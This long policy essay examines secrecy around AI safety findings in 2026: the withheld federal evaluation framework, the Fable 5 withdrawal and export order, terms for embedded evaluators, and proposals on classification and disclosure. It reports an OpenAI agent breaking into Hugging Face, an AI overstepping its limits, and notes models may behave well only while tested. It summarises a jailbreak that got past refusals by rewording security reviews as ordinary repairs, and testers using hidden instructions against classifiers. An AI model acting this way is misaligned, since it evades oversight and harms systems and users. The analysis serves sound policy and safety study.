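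The White House science office soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest blacked out. The pages revealed little except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents.

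The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. The accompanying index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record withheld | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
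| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

The government has a fair case for withholding the partners' names. It took the names from customer lists that companies had supplied in confidence, and such information has been easy to protect since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision. A published list would also show thieves which organisations have early access to a powerful model.

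The government's case for withholding the framework is weaker. It warned in the letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the exemption for national security covers only properly classified information. In August, a White House official had spoken of the framework as unclassified. The document may quote the classified threshold, or the document itself may have been classified later, but neither possibility obviously justifies withholding all seven pages. The government also identified the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework, so the public cannot read the legal argument either. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by early November.

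Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and also led to avoidable mistakes. Her point about mistakes matters more for safety. An outside expert who could read the rules might notice that they did not cover a certain kind of model or that 30 days was too short for a certain test.

### The withdrawal of two models in June

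The government had shown in June how much it could do without the framework. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards, and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to two sources familiar with Amazon cited by Fortune (2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models.

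The next day the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without an export licence. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had to infer which finding had prompted the order, much as George Davida had to guess in 1978 why the government wanted his encryption device kept secret.

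Anthropic had already shown Amazon's report privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped renegotiate the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had gathered programs with known flaws and others with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the programs for security problems but helped when the researchers asked for ordinary repairs. The researchers then worked by hand, in several steps, to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

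Moussouris concluded that this was normal defensive work and should never have led to an export control. In her view, nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing software. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work as slightly less defensive, because in one case the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. That is compatible with her description, since a good test of a repair often has to try the attack that the repair should stop.

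Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are correct, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and chose the expert who saw the report. Moussouris was also a long-standing critic of broad export controls. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, but the others had not read the report. Publishing it without any dangerous code would have let them check her conclusion and let other AI companies test their own models for the same weakness.

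### The government's account

The administration denies that it overreacted. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, an adviser to the President, said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic agrees that it considered the flaw too minor to justify a recall.

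Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one for this type of letter.

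Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency ban, though strong safeguards may still be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. Officials may also have worried about something other than the Amazon report. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the danger that a technology will reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

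The legal basis does not fit the order well. An essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted nearly all foreigners. The letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Without the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether officials misjudged a minor jailbreak or had a better, undisclosed reason.

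CAISI's independence has since also come into question. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If political officials influenced a test result, the secrecy of the tests would make this hard to detect.

### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. The classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time.

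Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may get a user only into this safety margin, whereas a "universal" jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The company put the Amazon finding in the minor group. It is now drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four points:

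- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

The Amazon finding would score very low on the first point if Anthropic's retests are right. It might score higher on the last point, since rewording a request is an obvious tactic. A published scale could have given Anthropic and the government specific criteria to debate in June.

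Anthropic admits that the repair, a new classifier, interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often and passes the blocked requests to a weaker model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that defenders do this work every day and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Her earlier claim that nobody could block the behaviour was wrong, but she was largely right about the side effects.

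Defenders went without both models for almost three weeks. They probably lost little on simple tasks, because other models could do the same work, which is also why the jailbreak was minor. They lost more on hard problems that only Mythos could handle, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" means in the June order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's pathway. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. This strengthens the case for publishing the framework, because companies need to know the rules the government may enforce.

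### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could make up for some of this government secrecy, but companies control what the evaluators see. In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies had privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

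The companies were discussing "embedded" evaluation, in which an evaluator's staff work inside the company. They feared that these staff would carry trade secrets to a rival. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Protecting trade secrets can also hide a risk. For example, the way a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests may be commercially valuable, but an evaluator may need to describe it to explain why the refusals fail. Another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and safety findings can lead to arguments and redactions.

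Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which covers six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
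| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Veto over reports | None | Assessors publish independently |

METR appears in both columns, so the two companies evidently did not bar it from working with a rival, though they may still restrict individual staff.

On paper, METR has greater freedom at Anthropic. An evaluator with an employee's access can find problems that nobody thought to include in an agreement and that an evaluator with a fixed scope may never see. A company can also treat almost anything unpublished as "confidential information". But OpenAI has given access to more organisations, and one may notice what another misses. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

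A delay can be useful if the company uses it to fix a flaw, as the makers of DNA screening software did. It is harder to justify when the finding is merely embarrassing, or when customers need it to decide whether to use a model. The value of OpenAI's term therefore depends on how long a delay the company can request and what happens if an assessor refuses.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners work for the government and can get a bank to change what it does, though they usually keep their findings confidential. METR can publish its findings but cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on publicity. Companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften a report without being asked.

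### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, while these terms were still being negotiated, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

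The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI's rules allowed. Both sides could be describing the same events accurately, because company policy can make a fact confidential even when an evaluator needs to know it. The dismissals also do not prove that OpenAI wanted to hide a particular danger.

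Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who is unsure of the rules now has a strong reason to keep quiet, which may affect safety. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a plain list of what its staff may tell an assessor without asking first. Its November agreements give assessors a right to publish, but that right will not help much if nobody tells them about a problem.

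### Safety research that companies do not publish

AI companies also keep some of their safety research private. The fullest collection of evidence is *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay from about mid-2025 that draws on published accounts and conversations with current and former staff. The essay expresses confidence that the practice exists but much less confidence about the motives.

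Accounts from OpenAI conflict on how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company did publish most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but added that other staff might feel more pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

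The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers there described growing caution about work that might help competitors or make the company's models look bad. Two senior people at Anthropic said that its researchers were largely free to publish, though they did not publish everything.

This is thin evidence for deliberate hoarding. It consists mostly of a few people's recollections, some anonymous, and nobody has counted how many useful findings each company withheld. Companies may also have innocent reasons for not publishing. A good paper takes weeks to write, and researchers under pressure to release the next model may not have time. Much safety work consists of small engineering improvements that no journal would publish. Some findings would help attackers or make competing models more capable.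 Researchers may also hold back early results that could cause a false alarm, and some worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

However, companies do have reasons to keep safety knowledge to themselves. A company known for the safest model can win business customers, and one that already has a good safeguard would gain if the law later required it. A company might also withhold a method that works but is too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company's own models lack it. In a 2025 study that the essay discusses, Sandhaus and colleagues found that people in the self-driving car industry regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

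Innocent explanations probably account for most unpublished work, which is also the essay's view. But a company that lacks a useful safeguard is just as badly off if its rival was simply too busy to publish it. Short research notes would solve the problem of time, and companies could share sensitive methods privately. Under a 2025 agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new dangerous capabilities. From what is public, the agreement does not seem to require them to share protective methods.

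### Which findings get out

The arrangements of 2026 favour some kinds of safety knowledge over others.

| Arrangement | What it lets out | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | Assessments, to developers and researchers whom officials choose | The tests, the threshold, the rules and the partners' names |
| The June export order | The fact of the ban | The government's own evaluation |
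| METR at Anthropic | METR's findings about risk | Details that Anthropic redacts |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Findings within the agreed scope, perhaps after a delay | Confidential details and problems outside the scope |
| Companies' own papers | Finished research, especially problems with a solution | Small improvements, sensitive methods and some awkward results |

None of these gives the public a reliable way to learn about accidents and near misses. Another *Scoop* from Axios (September 2026) reports that the federal framework has no process for companies to disclose real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The gap became obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some American states have reporting laws, but they did not cover the break-in, and the industry has no formal process of its own. The European Union requires developers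 of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the regulators do not have to share those reports with other companies.

An embedded evaluator might hear of such an incident and publish an account, but only if it happened at a company that had let the evaluator in. The smaller developers that the White House left out of its meetings may need the warning most. American reactor operators have had a system for sharing this kind of report since soon after Three Mile Island, and AI companies could copy that system without revealing how to build a model.

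## Proposals to classify AI safety findings, and the law that would apply

The US government can keep its own AI test results secret, but it has no general power to classify what a private company or university learns about AI. Mark and Scher think classifying dangerous AI research would be sound policy, but they conclude that Congress would first have to pass a law allowing it. Until then, officials have four older powers, each of which covers only some findings.

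| Power | AI findings it could cover | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Classification order | Results that the government owns, controls or has had produced | A company's own findings |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapon information in a model or its answers | Everything that is not nuclear |
| Secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | Anything nobody tries to patent |
| Export control | Models, and unpublished technical information that goes to foreigners | Published information |

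The law can therefore treat the same finding differently depending on who made it. If government testers discover that a model can help design a pathogen, officials can classify the result, but the company's staff can usually publish the same finding if they discover it on their own.

Restricted Data is the exception, because it covers private work too. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be Restricted Data even if the model assembled them from public sources. If anyone can download the model, its weights (the numbers that training produces) might also be Restricted Data, since the developer can no longer filter the answers. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone about to break the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers what the threshold is, because private conversations may work for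 a few large companies but not for smaller ones.

Export control is the power that officials have used. In June 2026 they used it to make Anthropic withdraw two models. For safety findings, though, it mainly restricts private sharing. A company might need a licence to explain an unpublished safeguard to a foreign evaluator, but not to post the explanation online. The 2013 rules on intrusion software created the same perverse incentive to publish findings rather than share them privately.

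### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected public information. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that Morland had combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A federal district judge agreed, with some apprehension, and barred publication while the case went on.

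This was very unusual, because American courts presume such a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The judge in the Progressive case thought publishing the hydrogen bomb article would meet that standard.

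The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, so no higher court ruled on the question and the decision binds no other court. An injunction also works only while nobody else publishes the secret. Several AI companies now test similar models for similar dangers, so one company could find and publish what another had been ordered to withhold.

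Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative risk, even of human extinction, would justify a prior restraint. Evidence that a model had lied to its testers would almost certainly not justify one. A complete recipe for a pandemic virus, or a working attack on encryption that banks still use, would come much closer. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, because people do not use weights to exchange ideas. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a dangerous model than from publishing a paper about the danger.

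Secrecy agreements avoid much of this difficulty, and the Supreme Court has upheld lifelong ones for intelligence employees. If the NSA required AI cryptographers to hold security clearances, as it was considering in December 2026, they might have to sign similar agreements. These could restrict more research than a classification law, which courts might strike down. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

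Officials can also rely on informal pressure. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If a company complies with an informal request, there may be no order for a court to review, and outsiders may never learn what the testers found.

A new law would have its own problems. An agency's important rules normally go through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a month or more of public comment in between. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process because models change faster than it allows. But security researchers used public comment to persuade the Commerce Department to shelve its flawed rule on intrusion software in 2015. Rules written without public comment would be more likely to cover safety work by accident.

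### Five kinds of AI safety finding

How strong the case for secrecy is depends on what a finding would give an attacker.

| Finding | What an attacker gains from publication | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Knowledge of which model helps most, and sometimes hazardous questions and answers | Developers, governments and evaluators. The public needs the overall result |
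| Weaknesses in safeguards | A working bypass, until someone repairs it | The developer first, then companies with similar safeguards, then customers |
| Evidence of misbehaviour by models | Usually little | Everyone who trains models or relies on them |
| Protective methods | Some hints about how to get round them | Every developer, especially small ones |
| Incident reports | Little, unless the report describes an open flaw | Other developers, regulators and the people affected |

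Secrecy is easiest to justify for tests of whether a model can help make weapons, but even there it limits what researchers and policymakers can learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who run or publish such studies risk breaking security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore test whether a model helps people with harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the relevant data is also classified, especially data on how states use AI. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that key evidence on biological weapons was confidential and that policymakers had to decide with incomplete information.

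Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well a harmless test predicts the dangerous ability. A government that had compared the two could publish how closely the results matched without describing the dangerous task. Attackers would learn almost nothing, and every company that uses the harmless tests would know how far to trust them.

Publication can also spoil a test. Companies train models on text from the internet, so a published question may end up in the training data along with its answer. The next model may then answer from memory and look more capable than it is. The error is more dangerous in tests of behaviour, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it is being tested. This is a good reason to withhold questions but not scores. Evaluators can reduce the problem by keeping most questions private and regularly writing new ones, while still publishing their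 methods, results and a few sample questions.

Weaknesses in safeguards often need to be kept secret only temporarily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers used hidden instructions to get past the company's classifiers, both before and after deployment. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses and then described them publicly in general terms.

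The case for secrecy is weakest for incident reports and evidence of misbehaviour. Some may contain a hazardous detail, such as a training method that reliably produces a deceptive model, but an editor can usually remove it without losing the warning. Protective methods are harder to judge, because publishing a filter's exact rules helps people evade it, while explaining how to build and test such a filter mostly helps other developers.

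### Closed laboratories and open research

People who worry about spies may also want more sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first, and better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second. The paper also recommends vetting staff who have access to sensitive AI capabilities and giving companies classified intelligence about threats. Some authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from these recommendations.

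This position is fairly persuasive. A stolen model could give a rival government all of the model's abilities, whereas a report on how the model failed a test gives away much less. Companies can protect the weights closely and still publish the report. But vetting may exclude foreign researchers who could have found a flaw, and a company that fears leaks may restrict its safety staff along with everyone else.

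*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers much stricter controls under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher thinks limiting computer chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The paper lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, including resident auditors, rewards for whistleblowers and review before publication. The limits would target research that makes AI more capable, but reviewers would also have to read safety papers to decide which ones contain such research. For example, a paper explaining why a model deceives people might also describe a better way to train one.

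Scher acknowledges a serious problem with enforcement. Around half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight advanced chips provide, and no known method could find every group of chips that small. Researchers often need far more computing power to confirm that an idea works in a large model, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the work at that stage. Even so, publication review would probably restrict law-abiding companies much more than a secret project.

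"Plan A", a proposal from the research group AI Futures Project, is at the other extreme. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Everyone could see almost anything that an AI researcher could see, and anyone could repeat the experiments. Governments could then notice a dangerous method and agree to ban it. But everyone would also learn how to build the most capable models, so the plan depends on a working agreement about what people may do with that knowledge. Without one, full openness could speed up the race to build them.

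Openness would also help outsiders check safety claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, but that would still be low for a field whose mistakes could be so serious. Navaie wants researchers to publish by default and to justify each exception, using four levels of disclosure.

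### A failed safeguard test on the disclosure ladder

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 disguised questions about making a dangerous virus, and the safeguards let it answer four of them, or 2 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Customers, regulators and every company with a similar safeguard need to know this.

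Navaie's ladder lets the evaluator treat each part of the result differently.

| Level | What Navaie would release | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data and overall results | The model, the date and the four failures in 200 |
| L1, public with redactions | The work without its hazardous details | The test method, without the disguised questions or the answers |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders | The wording that worked, for government testers and other affected companies |
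| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for delay now, the rest later | The bypass technique, once the developer has repaired the safeguard |

A committee would decide what to withhold. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert. The members would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that might do, whether redaction or limited access would help, which level applies, and when to reconsider. If a company used the test to justify releasing the model, a standing body that keeps minutes would have to decide. The members would sign a public log, and anyone could challenge the restriction before a new committee.

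The hardest decision is who should see the four answers. A few biologists may need to see them to judge whether they would work, which suggests controlled access. The controls should perhaps be permanent, since repairing the safeguard would not make the answers harmless.

Timing also matters, because while the bypass still works, attackers can learn even from the overall score that it is worth trying. A short silence while the developer makes a repair seems reasonable, as it was for DNA screening. If people have already downloaded the weights, however, the developer cannot repair their copies, so the evaluator should probably publish the score soon and keep the technique under controlled access.

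The ladder is still a proposal. Navaie tested the scoring system for research papers on eight papers, which gives little evidence of how a committee would handle a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure. Journals, funders or regulators would have to require the public log, because a company with something to hide is unlikely to publish one voluntarily.

### The nuclear classifier and the Frontier Model Forum

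One existing arrangement lets a company benefit from secret knowledge without seeing it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment. It then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, and kept the list's classification low enough to share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

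The two sides also had to test the classifier without the NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic exposing its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the agency, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were right.

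Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 per cent chance of making no mistakes on them. In ordinary use nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. Anthropic did find false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. Reviewing flagged conversations together, in a further step, showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

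Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, says the promise that Claude will not help build a bomb is security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf argues that the classifier is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. The Progressive case partly answers this argument, because Morland pieced together a sensitive article without access to secret files, and a model might do the same. But Anthropic's announcement does not include the NNSA's list, so outsiders cannot judge whether the classifier screens for the right things.

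The arrangement also depends on good relations between one company and the government. In early 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. A dispute unrelated to the classifier could have cut off the expertise behind it.

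Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. The Forum has also looked for safety work that doesn't require secret information. In 2025 it held workshops with nuclear security experts, who warned that companies could hardly assess the risk of AI-assisted weapon design without classified information. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) reports that participants instead studied how AI might help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a power station.

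That choice made the discussion possible, and it was sensible because getting the material is the main obstacle for a would-be bomb maker. But details of how particular sites protect themselves are often secret too, so companies still struggle to design realistic tests. The Forum plans to develop shared tests that use no classified or sensitive information. Like the reactor operators in INPO, its members can help one another without telling the public everything, but they compete with one another and have more to lose by sharing a good method.

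### What rival states could share

Rival governments could start by sharing incident reports and evidence of misbehaviour by AI models, which they could do without first inspecting each other's laboratories. If an American company found that a common training method made models hide their mistakes, warning Chinese developers would reveal little about how to build a better model. The warning could also protect Americans, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control may do damage abroad.

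Protective methods are harder to share. A government could openly explain the principle of a safeguard, as with permissive action links, but helping a rival install it might require engineers to study each other's systems. Unrepaired weaknesses and detailed tests of weapon-making ability are even harder to share, because the recipient could use them in an attack.

Two governments that agreed to limit dangerous research would also need to check each other's compliance. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the code broke the agreement, which would protect the company's other secrets. But both governments would have to trust the system to recognise violations and not help conceal them. To establish that trust, they would have to share a good deal of safety research about the system.
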